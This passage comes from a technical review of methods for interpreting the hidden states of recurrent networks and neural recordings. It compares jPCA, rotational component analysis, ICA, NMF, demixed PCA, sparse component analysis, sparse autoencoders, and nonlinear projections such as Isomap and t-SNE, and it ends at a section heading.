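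In practice, noise and limited precision set a maximum on n, so a large enough finite automaton could always imitate the network. Wiles and colleagues argue that the dynamical description is still better. For a network that counted to 49, the automaton would need 100 states, while the dynamical description uses four eigenvectors and explains why the network could handle strings longer than those it was trained on.

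The same analysis explains why these networks are hard to train. Both eigenvalues have to be close to −1, the value at which a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling, so a small change in the weights can destroy the solution. After the third million training inputs, none of Wiles and Elman's networks worked beyond n = 11.

The same method extends to networks that learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ. While such a network reads b's, its state moves away from a fixed point along one direction, counting down the b's, and toward it along another, counting up for the c's. In a version with two hidden units, the matching eigenvalues were about −0.73 for a and −1.42 for b, and about −0.76 for b and −1.34 for c, so the product of each pair is close to 1.

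### Rotations and jPCA

Researchers who record from a brain don't know its update rule, so they have to estimate the dynamics from the data. Churchland and colleagues proposed a method called jPCA in 2012 for recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that were reaching for targets. It reduces the data to six principal components and then fits the equation

ẋ = M x

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x. The matrix M has to be skew-symmetric, meaning that Mᵀ = −M. This makes xᵀM x zero for every x, so the fitted velocity is always at right angles to the state, and the state can only rotate. jPCA then plots the data in the plane with the fastest rotation.

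jPCA thus uses time order but still assumes orthogonality. The planes of rotation of a skew-symmetric matrix are at right angles to one another, and the motion within each is circular. A real network's cycle may be an ellipse. If the state follows x = 2 cos t and y = sin t, it turns at an average rate of one radian per unit of time, but the best skew-symmetric fit gives 0.8. The initial PCA also removes any rotation outside the first six components.

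Churchland and colleagues found that the neural activity rotated in the same direction for many different reaches, and took this as evidence that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system rather than encoding features of the movement. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, reanalysed data from 218 of the neurons under 108 conditions. The neurons reached their peak activity in roughly the same order for every reach. A consistent order is enough to produce a curved path. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other traces a circle.

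Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons that each had one bump of activity, with a random height in every condition and a peak 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's. jPCA, which subtracts the average over conditions by default, returned noise. It produced circles when the whole sequence started earlier in some conditions than in others, but the circles disappeared when all the neurons peaked together. The researchers also used linear regression to fit the real recordings to a figure of eight, and the fit carried over to conditions they had left out.

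These results show that rotations in jPCA are weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The results don't rule out a dynamical system, which could itself produce the sequence of peaks. PCA can also create oscillations from smooth data (the phantom oscillations). In an artificial network, one can test a rotation by holding the input constant and checking whether the Jacobian has complex eigenvalues that correspond to the same period.

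*Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced rotational component analysis (RCA). RCA drops the initial PCA and searches all planes for one where the state circulates steadily in one direction. For centred coordinates x₁ and x₂, it measures x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁, which is positive for anticlockwise motion and negative for clockwise. A plane's score is proportional to this quantity's squared mean divided by its variance, so a small but steady rotation can score higher than a large, irregular one.

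Chen and colleagues tested the planes on mice that had learned to pull a lever after a tone. They found each plane from activity at rest, then measured how steeply the chance of a pull changed with the brain's position in the plane when the tone came. They also trained a recurrent network with 64 hidden units to respond strongly after a randomly timed cue, and measured how steeply the strength of its response changed. These are the gradients:

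| Method | Mice | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| RCA | 0.151 | 0.268 |
| jPCA | 0.078 | 0.255 |
| PCA | 0.050 | 0.254 |

In the mice, the RCA plane held only 0.6% of the variance, against 87% for the PCA plane, but the RCA plane predicted responses much better. As a control, Chen and colleagues shuffled the time points, which nearly removed the rotation. This control is fairly weak because shuffling also destroys the smoothness of the data. The prediction of behaviour is stronger evidence because the search for the plane used no information about the lever.

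In the recurrent network, the three methods gave nearly the same result. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simple task made the network low-dimensional, so all three found much the same plane. The RCA plane did better than all 1,000 random planes, so its relation to the response was not typical of arbitrary planes. But if ordinary PCA does almost as well, the results from this network are not evidence that finding the important plane requires looking for rotations.

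### Where fixed-point analysis fails

Fixed points are defined for a constant input, so analyzing them suits some tasks better than others. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a different constant input for each. Every orbit had a fixed point in its middle that did not exist without the input. The Jacobian at that point predicted the frequency well, even though the state stayed far from it.

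A network that reads text gets a new input at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised their networks at an input of zero, which was reasonable because the average word vector was almost zero and most words had little effect. In other networks, the input may have too much effect for this to work. For example, the networks that imitated hidden Markov models settled at a single point without noise but followed orbits when noise was added.

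Changing inputs can also produce growth that can't be seen from any single Jacobian. Suppose one input gives the Jacobian J from the earlier example and another gives its transpose, Jᵀ. Both have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so a deviation eventually dies out if either input stays constant. But if the inputs alternate, deviations grow by a factor of about 1.96 every two steps. This growth requires oblique modes, because if each matrix had orthogonal modes with the same eigenvalues, no step could make a deviation longer.

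Slow regions raise a different problem, because the analyst has to decide how slow is slow enough. The sheet in the moving-average network contained only two true fixed points. States elsewhere on the sheet drifted noticeably over 1,000 seconds but hardly moved during a normal run of about 30 seconds. Whether such a point counts as a memory therefore depends on the length of the task.

A region can be slow without containing a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak give an example in which two fixed points merge and disappear, leaving what they call a ghost, where trajectories still funnel through and slow down. Linearising at a ghost is useful if the linear part of the motion is larger than both the remaining drift and the curvature. One has to check this at each point, because a small q guarantees only that the drift is small.

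Fixed-point analysis is harder still for high-dimensional tasks. Sussillo and Barak deliberately used simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on others. If a network stored 20 independent bits the way theirs stored three, it would need more than a million stable points, besides the saddles between them. A search from a few hundred starting states would find only a small fraction of these points and couldn't show that the rest follow the same pattern.

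Each fixed point also has as many modes as the network has hidden units, so an analyst must choose which to examine. Maheswaranathan and colleagues focused on the slowest modes, which carried the running total but not the effect of "not" or "extremely". Choosing modes by how long they last can therefore miss a variable that the network uses only briefly.

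## Linear decompositions that replace or relax orthogonality

Fixed-point analysis takes its oblique axes from the network's update rule. Several other methods work from recorded hidden states, as PCA does, but choose the axes by some criterion other than variance and right angles. Most of them approximate the matrix of states as a product,

X ≈ S D

where each row of D is a direction in the state space and the matching column of S holds the states' scores along it. A good fit can't determine the directions. For any invertible matrix R, the scores S R and the directions R⁻¹D give exactly the same product. PCA chooses among these possibilities by requiring orthogonal directions and ranking them by variance. The other methods make different assumptions about the network, and each can mislead when its assumption is wrong.

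### Factor rotation

Factor analysis treats each observed variable as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus its own noise. The weights are called loadings. The covariances don't determine a unique set of factors, so psychologists have long rotated the factors until most loadings are close to zero and the rest are large. Varimax, the best-known rotation, does this by maximising the variance of the squared loadings while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Oblique rotations, such as promax and oblimin, let the factors correlate.

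In factor analysis, "orthogonal" means that the factors are uncorrelated, not that their directions in the state space are at right angles. The two variables in the earlier 60-degree example are independent, so an orthogonal rotation in this sense could recover them if the analyst first divides the PCA scores by their standard deviations. Rotating the scores without this scaling keeps the directions at right angles.

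Rotation assumes that each variable affects only some of the hidden units. Suppose one unit carries a, a second carries b, and a third carries their sum. The variables' directions are (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), which are 60 degrees apart. Each contains one zero, but so does PC2, (0.71, −0.71, 0), so counting zeros can't show which two of the three directions belong to the variables. If a fourth unit carries only a and a fifth carries only b, the variables' directions have two zeros each, and no other direction in their plane has more than one. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* examines more generally when zeros in the loadings make them identifiable, for independent factors.

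Some recurrent networks have such zeros. In Dorrell and colleagues' networks, which had non-negative activations and a penalty on activity, each variable often had its own units. If a network spreads every variable over all its units, a rotation will still return the axes that score best, and the output won't show that the zeros are missing.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for scores that are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The 60-degree example shows how this can settle what covariance leaves open. Let a and b be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The PCA scores are 0.87(a + b) and 0.5(a − b). Dividing them by their standard deviations gives

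p = 0.71(a + b) and q = 0.71(a − b)

The scores p and q are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, but the same is true of any pair obtained by rotating them. Covariance therefore can't determine which rotation to use.

The fourth power can. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis is the average of y⁴ minus 3, and it is zero for a normal distribution. Every rotated score has the form y = cos φ · a + sin φ · b for some angle φ, and because a and b are independent,

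kurtosis(y) = cos⁴φ · kurtosis(a) + sin⁴φ · kurtosis(b)

Here a⁴ and b⁴ are always 1, so a and b both have a kurtosis of −2. The kurtosis of y is −1 at 45 degrees, where p lies, −1.25 at 30 degrees, and −2 at 0 and 90 degrees. Turning the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore recovers a and b. Regressing the hidden states on these scores then gives the original directions, 60 degrees apart. The order, sign and scale of the components remain arbitrary.

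The earlier network with orthogonal directions and a correlation of 0.5 had the same covariance matrix as the 60-degree network, but with binary variables their states are distributed differently. The 60-degree network's states occupy the corners of a rhombus equally often, while the correlated network's states occupy the corners of a square, with two opposite corners three times as common as the other two. This difference is available to ICA, but standard ICA still can't recover both a and b in the correlated network because it always returns uncorrelated scores.

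This is a limitation for networks that process language or control movement, because their task variables are often correlated. ICA also fails if more than one variable follows a normal distribution, since the kurtosis of any mixture of normal variables is zero. Nearly normal variables cause a milder version of the problem, in which chance differences in the sample determine the angle.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

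Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the squared error of the product S D but requires all scores and all entries of the directions to be zero or positive. This assumes that a variable can only add activity. NMF suits the uncentred states of logistic or ReLU units, but not those of tanh units, which can be negative.

Suppose a and b are never negative and move the state along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). All the states then lie in the 60-degree wedge between these directions. NMF can fit them perfectly with this wedge or any wider one that contains it, including the full quarter-plane between the two unit axes. The edges of the narrowest wedge that contains the states are the true directions only if a is sometimes active without b, and b without a. Extra hidden units may rule out some of these wedges, because the edges must not be negative on any unit.

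### Methods that use labels

An analyst who knows which variables to look for can use their values. Linear discriminant analysis takes states that belong to labelled groups, such as singular and plural subjects, and finds the direction w that maximises

variance between the groups along w / variance within the groups along w

With more than two groups, linear discriminant analysis returns several directions, which need not be orthogonal. In the 60-degree network with labels for a and a little noise, b causes almost all the variance within groups. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance is then greatest along (1, −0.58). This is the direction for reading a, which differs from the direction along which a moves the state. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* illustrates how such a component can isolate one task variable even though every neuron responds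 to several.

Demixed PCA (dPCA) estimates both kinds of direction. For each labelled variable, it averages the states over all the other variables, then looks for a reading direction and a storage direction that together reconstruct those averages from the full states. In the example, the averages for variable a fall along (1, 0). Reading the state with (1, −0.58) and placing the result along (1, 0) reproduces them exactly. Directions for different variables can meet at any angle.

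Neither method will find a variable for which nobody has supplied labels. Discriminant analysis can also find a direction that the network doesn't use, as Bullinaria showed in the comparison described below.

### Methods that use the readout

A hidden unit with a large activation has little effect on an output unit if the weight between them is tiny. Sanger (1989) therefore analysed contributions, each the product of a hidden unit's activation, its weight to an output unit, and the sign of the correct output. A positive contribution pushes the output towards its target. Sanger calculated contributions for a small version of NETtalk, arranged them by output unit, hidden unit and input, and ran PCA on the slice for one output unit or one hidden unit at a time.

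Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, extended this to networks that add hidden units one by one during training. In these networks, the inputs also connect directly to the outputs, so hidden activations alone don't fully explain the outputs. They put all the contributions into a single matrix and applied PCA, followed by a varimax rotation. The hardest task was to distinguish two interlocking spirals of 97 points each. The components reflected the symmetry of the spirals but did not separate the two.

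Part of the trouble was that the earlier analysis used the correlation matrix of the contributions, which amounts to dividing each contribution by its standard deviation. If a contribution is w × h, its standard deviation is |w| times that of h, so the division removes the size of the weight, which was the reason for using contributions. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, used the covariance matrix instead and dropped the sign of the target, which the network doesn't have when it computes its output. The second and fourth components then separated the spirals, except for 11 points on each. Before rotation, the components were still orthogonal, but in the space of contributions rather than activations.

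Rescaling a ReLU unit and its weights can change the principal components of the activations, but it doesn't change any contribution to the output. None of these papers mentions this advantage of using contributions. However, PCA of contributions still ranks directions by variance and can miss contributions that cancel. In the earlier four-state matrix with the readout (1, −1), the contributions are the first activation and the negative of the second, so their first principal component gives the same two wrong signs as before.

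In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria compared several techniques on one network related to NETtalk. The network had 300 hidden units and had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words perfectly. Clustering put "give" with long-vowel words like "gibe", and "pint" with words like "tint", although the network pronounced them all correctly. The distances between states were all rather similar, so the states had little cluster structure. The first three principal components explained only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, and they misplaced the same exceptions.

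Discriminant analysis perfectly separated 160 examples of the long and short "i", but it also perfectly separated them after Bullinaria assigned them to groups at random, as expected in a space with more dimensions than examples. With all 511 examples in the training words, 98% of the variance along the discriminant direction lay between the true groups, compared with 61% for random groups. The direction still misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly.

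A simpler method was available for this network because each speech sound had its own output unit. Bullinaria could project the states onto the readout weights for each sound, which gives the outputs before squashing. The difference between the two weight vectors for "i" is the direction that determines which sound gets the higher output. Discriminant analysis gave a direction 113 degrees away from this one, but the angle was 24 degrees in a network with only 30 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task. With spare hidden units, many directions evidently separate the groups without influencing the output. Bullinaria also found that the words closest to the boundary between the sounds tended to fail first when he damaged the network by shrinking its weights, which supports the projection as an account of what the network does.

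Sanger, Shultz and his colleagues, and Bullinaria tested these methods on feedforward networks. In a recurrent network, the hidden state feeds into both the readout and the recurrent weights. The network may have to retain whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural until the verb, even when that information contributes nothing to the current prediction. Projections onto the readout would miss it. An analyst could also use the recurrent weights to calculate contributions to the next hidden state, but there would be one for every pair of hidden units.

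### Sparse component analysis

Sparse component analysis (SCA) uses neither labels nor the readout. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, a paper that *Neuron* published in 2026, start from the idea that a brain area or network performs several computations whose timing can vary. A monkey, for instance, can prepare a reach for a long or a short time before executing it. If two computations are not always active together, the scores belonging to each should be near zero for part of the time. SCA minimises

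‖X − S D‖² + λ₁ × (sum of the absolute scores) + λ₂ × ‖D Dᵀ − I‖²

where the scores S are a linear function of the states and every direction has length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second favours scores that are often near zero. The third is zero when all the directions are orthogonal and grows with the squares of their dot products. By default, the method also gives more weight to moments of low activity, so that strong activity during a movement doesn't hide weaker activity before it.

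The second term chooses axes within a plane much as kurtosis does in ICA. Suppose two computations never overlap, so the scores are (1, 0) during one and (0, 1) during the other, and their absolute values always add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both scores always have absolute value 0.71 and the sum rises to 1.41, although the reconstruction is just as good. In *Sparse component analysis*, a tutorial on the paper, Musacchio ran a reduced version of the method that only rotates the two leading principal components. In simulated data with two partly overlapping processes, this raised the average correlation with the true processes from about 0.63 to 0.85.

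Too much overlap reverses the preference. Let each computation be active for one unit of time, with an overlap of τ. On the true axes, the absolute scores add up to 2 over the whole period. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, they add up to 1.41 per unit of time whether one computation is active or both, and the whole period lasts 2 − τ. The rotated axes are therefore sparser when

1.41 × (2 − τ) < 2

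which happens when τ is above about 0.59. (Zimnik and colleagues give the limit as roughly 58%.) One axis then shows what the two computations have in common and the other shows how they differ. Zimnik and colleagues consider this acceptable, because an experiment in which two processes nearly always coincide gives little reason to call them separate.

SCA relaxes orthogonality but still penalizes departures from it. The default λ₂ is set so that the penalty would equal 10% of the initial reconstruction error if every pair of directions had a dot product of 0.1. Two directions at 60 degrees have a dot product of 0.5. In a model with only two factors, the penalty for this angle would be two and a half times the initial reconstruction error, which would push SCA strongly away from the correct answer in the 60-degree example. With eight factors, one such pair would add a penalty of only about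 9% of that error.

With many factors and no orthogonality penalty (λ₂ = 0), SCA split the activity for outward and return reaches into largely separate factors, even though the subspaces for the two reaches overlapped considerably when compared directly. ICA split the activity in the same way. Strict orthogonality sometimes gave more mixed factors and took 1.8 times as long on one dataset.

In the main test, monkeys reached for one of eight targets, held the position and returned. Eight SCA factors from the motor cortex captured almost the same variance as a PCA with the same weighting. But each SCA factor was active mainly during one phase (preparing, moving or holding still), whereas the principal components mixed these phases. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each factor from the factors for a single phase, which they had found separately using the known timing of the phases.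 The average fit (R²) was 0.93 for SCA, 0.79 for PCA and 0.72 for randomly rotated components. Demixed PCA, given labels for reach direction, found factors that depended on direction but mixed the phases.

The researchers also scored how strongly several methods concentrated each factor in one phase, using data that still included the average response over all directions. SCA and NMF both scored 1.30, PCA followed by a varimax rotation of the scores 1.12, and ICA 1.05. NMF captured much less of the variance because it can't represent activity that rises for one direction and falls for the opposite one. These results suggest that a preference for sparse scores matters more than the choice of algorithm. Zimnik and colleagues offer PCA with varimax as a fast approximation.

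A method that looks for factors with separate timing might produce them even when the data don't contain them. When the researchers applied SCA only to the preparation period, where they expected no further division, its factors were no more concentrated in time than those of PCA. They also applied SCA to a recurrent network known to use oscillations, and it recovered the oscillations, although it could have cut each cycle into a sequence of brief events.

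Their other recurrent network had 128 tanh units and had learned 15 tasks, most of which required it to report a direction that depended on earlier inputs. Single units were active in many phases of many tasks. One SCA factor followed the relevant stimulus, whichever of two input channels it came through. Another appeared to carry the decision. It ordered the possible directions one way when the network had to remember a direction and report it, and in reverse when the network had to report the opposite direction. A third changed abruptly at the signal to respond, in much the same way in every task.

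These factors fit an earlier analysis of the same network's dynamics, which found that the network reuses components across tasks. However, the evidence for what each factor does is mainly plots, and the researchers didn't test whether changing a factor's value changes the network's response. They warn against inferring what a factor does from when it is active, such as concluding from their own data that a factor active just before a movement ends is a factor for stopping.

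SCA is a poor choice for networks that hold several values at the same time. Suppose a network stores two independent bits as 1 or −1 on orthogonal axes, as in the task of remembering the latest pulses. The absolute scores on these true axes always add up to 2. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, one score is 0 and the other is 1.41 or −1.41, so the absolute scores add up to 1.41. SCA therefore selects the rotated axes, which mix the two bits, while ICA would find the true ones.

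The method is mainly attractive for exploring data without a list of variables. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* used it because the paper's labelled comparisons required an informed guess about which skills were relevant at each moment and couldn't show how the underlying factors changed over time.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far return at most as many directions as there are hidden units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find more directions, on the assumption that the state encodes many features in superposition but only a few are active at once. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, describe superposition as an opportunity to extract interpretable features from otherwise opaque networks.

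For a hidden state h, a standard SAE computes

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = D z + b

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z). The vector z holds the feature activations, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Together these directions form the dictionary, which is overcomplete if it has more features than h has entries. The columns normally have length 1, and nothing requires them to be orthogonal. As *Position* (2025) explains, ordinary autoencoders often compress their input into fewer numbers, while sparse ones rely on a penalty on z.

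Another version caps the number of active features. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a dictionary of 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 largest activations for each state. *ESSI* (2026) lists this top-K design, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs as common variants.

The ReLU allows an SAE to read more features than there are hidden units. For example, the network of Sharma and colleagues stored five features in a pentagon in two dimensions. If one feature is active with a value of 1, the dot product of the state with that feature's direction is 1, with the two neighbouring directions 0.31, and with the other two −0.81. Subtracting a little more than 0.31 before the ReLU leaves only the correct feature active, and a larger encoder weight can restore its size.

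If two features whose directions are 144 degrees apart are active together, the state lies exactly along the feature direction between them, at 0.62 of that feature's usual length. No method could tell from this state alone whether two features are active or one weaker feature. An SAE would represent the state with the single feature because that gives a lower sparsity penalty. Features are therefore identifiable only if they are rarely active together or if the network has enough dimensions to keep such sums distinct from single features.

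The penalty can also make an SAE learn features that the network doesn't have. For example, a network might have one feature for "plural subject" and another for "inside a relative clause", with directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart. When both have an activation of 1, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A separate feature for the combination needs an activation of only 1.73, the length of the sum of the two directions. An SAE with room in its dictionary can therefore lower its loss by adding a feature for plural subjects in relative clauses. PC1 suggested the same false code in the earlier example.

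Researchers have observed feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* that no dictionary size gives the correct set of features. When they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, a feature for Einstein broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

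The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of a language model with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. A feature found with only one seed is therefore weak evidence of a unit of the network's computation, and finding it again with other seeds strengthens that evidence. SAEs may still be useful for generating hypotheses, and *Position* recommends them for discovering unknown concepts.

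Most SAE research concerns transformers, but some recent work studies state-space language models, which carry a recurrent state from token to token. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares Mamba-130m, a state-space model, with Pythia-70m, a transformer, by recording which SAE features are active at each token of a 10-million-token text. The Mamba dictionary has 12,288 features for 768 dimensions, and the Pythia dictionary has 32,768 for 512. The paper acknowledges that this difference could affect the comparison but argues that the way Mamba groups its features is too distinctive to result from dictionary size.

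The comparison also calls for caution because SAE features depend on the random seed. It needs a baseline showing how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ. In addition, the Mamba features come from the activations passed between layers, which show what the model is using at a token but not everything it is storing for later. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state itself, which is closer to the hidden state studied in the rest of this literature.

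The table compares the methods by what they optimise, what they assume and where they fail.

| Method | What it optimises | Main assumption | When the axes are identifiable | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance retained | Orthogonal directions, uncorrelated scores | Eigenvalues differ | Oblique or correlated variables |
| Oblique factor rotation | Loadings near zero | Each variable affects few units | Enough zeros in the right places | Variables spread over all units |
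| ICA | Independence of the scores | Independent variables | At most one variable is normal | Correlated variables |
| NMF | Reconstruction error with no negative entries | Variables only add activity | Enough zeros, as when variables are sometimes active alone | Variables with two-way effects |
| Discriminant analysis | Variance between groups relative to variance within them | The labels match the network's variables | Many more states than units | Finds separating directions the network doesn't use |
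| Demixed PCA | Reconstruction of averages for each label | The labels match the network's variables | Labels cover the combinations of variables | Unlabelled variables |
| PCA of contributions | Variance of activation × output weight | Large contributions matter most | Eigenvalues differ | Cancelling contributions, information stored for later |
| SCA | Reconstruction, sparse scores, near-orthogonal directions | Computations are active at different times | Overlap below about 58% in the two-factor case | Values held at the same time |
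| SAE | Reconstruction with few active features | Many features, few active at once | Features rarely coincide or their sums stay distinct | Feature splitting, dependence on the seed |

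## Nonlinear methods for curved and fractal sets of states

The linear methods all describe a state as a weighted sum of fixed directions, which suits some variables badly, such as angles. Suppose a network tracks an angle θ by placing its state at (cos θ, sin θ), on a ring of radius 1. If all angles are equally common, each coordinate has variance 0.5 and the covariance is zero. PCA then finds two components that each explain 50% of the variance, although the network tracks only one variable.

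States that depend on the same angle can spread across more dimensions. If each hidden unit responds only to a narrow range of angles, the states also vary with cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ and so on. With three such pairs of equal size, PCA gives six dimensions, but the states still form a single closed curve.

### Intrinsic dimension

In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, Perich (2026) distinguishes embedding dimension from intrinsic dimension, which researchers often confuse. PCA estimates the embedding dimension, the number of dimensions of the flat space that the states occupy. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state within the set. A sheet of paper folded into an origami crane has an embedding dimension of three and an intrinsic dimension of two.

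Perich's main example is a recording of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat moves around. The activity of hundreds of these cells took up about six dimensions under PCA, but it lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. One explanation is that the grid has three axes, each with an angle whose sine and cosine add two dimensions, but any two of the angles determine the third, so only two can vary independently.

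One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension is to count pairs of states that are closer together than some radius r, then double r and count again. On a curve, the number of close pairs doubles. On a surface it quadruples, and in general it grows by a factor of 2^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. The estimate is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the counts. For the ring of radius 1, it depends on the radii:

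| Radii | Pairs within the smaller | Pairs within the larger | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 3.2% | 6.4% | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 100% | 1.58 |

At large radii, the ring's curvature brings in extra pairs. At radii smaller than the noise, the estimate rises towards the number of hidden units, because noise spreads the states in every direction. The estimate is trustworthy only if it stays about the same over a range of radii in between. With recurrent networks, a slow trajectory across a surface can also look one-dimensional, because most of a state's neighbors are the states just before and after it, so it is wise to leave out pairs from the same run that are close in time.

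### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA replaces the dot product between states with another measure of similarity:

1. Choose a kernel k(x, x′). A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 with distance.
2. Calculate the kernel for every pair of the T states, which gives a T × T matrix.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting the mean of its row and the mean of its column from each entry, then adding the overall mean.
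4. Find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each one gives every state a score on a new component.

Kernel PCA with the ordinary dot product as its kernel is ordinary PCA. With other kernels, it can find variables that no straight axis shows. For example, on the four states (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the squared dot-product kernel is 4 if two states match in both signs or in neither, and 0 otherwise. After centring, one component remains, and it gives the exclusive-or of the two signs by separating the states with equal signs from those with unequal signs.

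In this example, the states hold only the two signs, and the kernel multiplied them. Finding exclusive-or this way is therefore no evidence that the network has computed it.

The distance-based kernel preserves similarities between nearby states but makes all pairs much farther apart than σ equally dissimilar. With a very large σ, kernel PCA becomes ordinary PCA. Kernel PCA also doesn't reduce the ring to one dimension. On the ring, the kernel depends only on the difference between two angles, so the components are sine and cosine waves, and plotting the first two gives a ring again.

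### Isomap

Isomap measures distance along the set of states instead of straight through the space:

1. Link each state to its nearest neighbors.
2. For every pair of states, find the length of the shortest route along the links.
3. Place the states in a few dimensions so that the straight-line distances match these lengths as closely as possible.

Isomap turns three quarters of the ring into a straight line of length 4.71, the length of the arc. It preserves distances along the set but not straight-line distances, so the ends of the arc, which were 1.41 apart in the state space, are 4.71 apart on the line. The unrolled plot therefore hides something important if the readout depends on the straight-line arrangement of the states.

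A full ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, but no method can lay it on a line without cutting it. Isomap draws a ring of radius 1 as a larger ring, with opposite points 2.83 apart instead of 3.14, their distance along the original ring. Wrong links between points are a more serious problem. The ends of a 350-degree arc of the same radius are only 0.17 apart, so a link of that length would close the arc into a ring. If the states form widely separated clusters, there may be no chain of links between them.

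### Autoencoders

In an autoencoder for visualisation, an encoder compresses each state into two or three numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the state from the code. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt states. If both parts are linear, the best code spans the same plane as the leading principal components. With nonlinear layers, the code can follow a curved surface.

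The autoencoder preserves whatever reduces the squared error, so it can ignore a low-variance variable just as PCA does. Distances within the code have no fixed meaning, because if part of the code is stretched, a flexible decoder can undo the stretch without changing the error. Two training runs may therefore give plots with different shapes. A one-number code also fails on the ring, because every continuous encoder gives some pair of opposite angles the same code. One advantage over the other methods is that the decoder turns any point on the plot back into a hidden state.

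### t-SNE and UMAP

The most common nonlinear plots come from t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep each state's neighbors close to it. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out the steps of t-SNE:

1. For each state i, give every other state j a probability proportional to exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²), so that nearby states get most of the probability. Choose σᵢ so that the effective number of neighbors equals a setting called the perplexity.
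2. Average the probability of j given i and that of i given j, and divide by the number of states. The result is Pᵢⱼ.
3. Place a point y for each state on a plane, and calculate Qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and sums to 1 over all pairs.
4. Move the points to reduce the sum of Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ).

UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbors, then pulls linked points together on the plane and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. Both methods preserve much of the information about which states are neighbors, but they distort distances, densities and cluster sizes.

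The distance between two clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot does not reliably measure their distance in the state space. In t-SNE, Pᵢⱼ is almost zero for two states in different clusters, so their term in the sum that t-SNE minimizes is almost zero wherever the clusters end up. The distance between the clusters on the plot therefore depends largely on the starting positions and the general repulsion between points.

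Even a wide gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't show that two clusters are well separated. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset there is another with arbitrarily weak separation and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. The proof adds a constant to every squared distance, which multiplies all the terms in step 1 by the same factor, and this factor cancels when the terms are turned into probabilities. Suppose states are 1 apart within clusters and 10 apart between them. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 100.005 and 100.5. States in different clusters are now only 0.5% farther apart than states in the same cluster, instead of ten times as far, but the possible plots are the same.

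Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's, but a cluster tree showed the difference. An exact impostor may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so one for thousands of states would not fit in 70 hidden units. But independent noise in many units has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

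The plots can also be unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were almost equally far from one another, changed the distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different plots. In another test, adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the clusters in the plot. t-SNE also often places outliers inside ordinary clusters. However distant a state is, its probabilities in step 1 still sum to 1, so it has neighbors that pull it in.

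These proofs concern t-SNE, but UMAP has similar problems in practice. On images of handwritten digits, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP drastically separated 4s and 7s from 1s, although some of those images were close by the paper's own measure of distance. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that with either method, the relative positions and sizes of clusters may not match those in the original space. UMAP is also partly random, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two runs with the same settings that give different arrangements.

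There are also proofs that t-SNE will show compact, well-separated clusters if the data contain them. A t-SNE plot is therefore a reasonable place to look for candidate groups, as long as the analyst then measures the distances between them in the state space.

### A curved surface in trained recurrent networks

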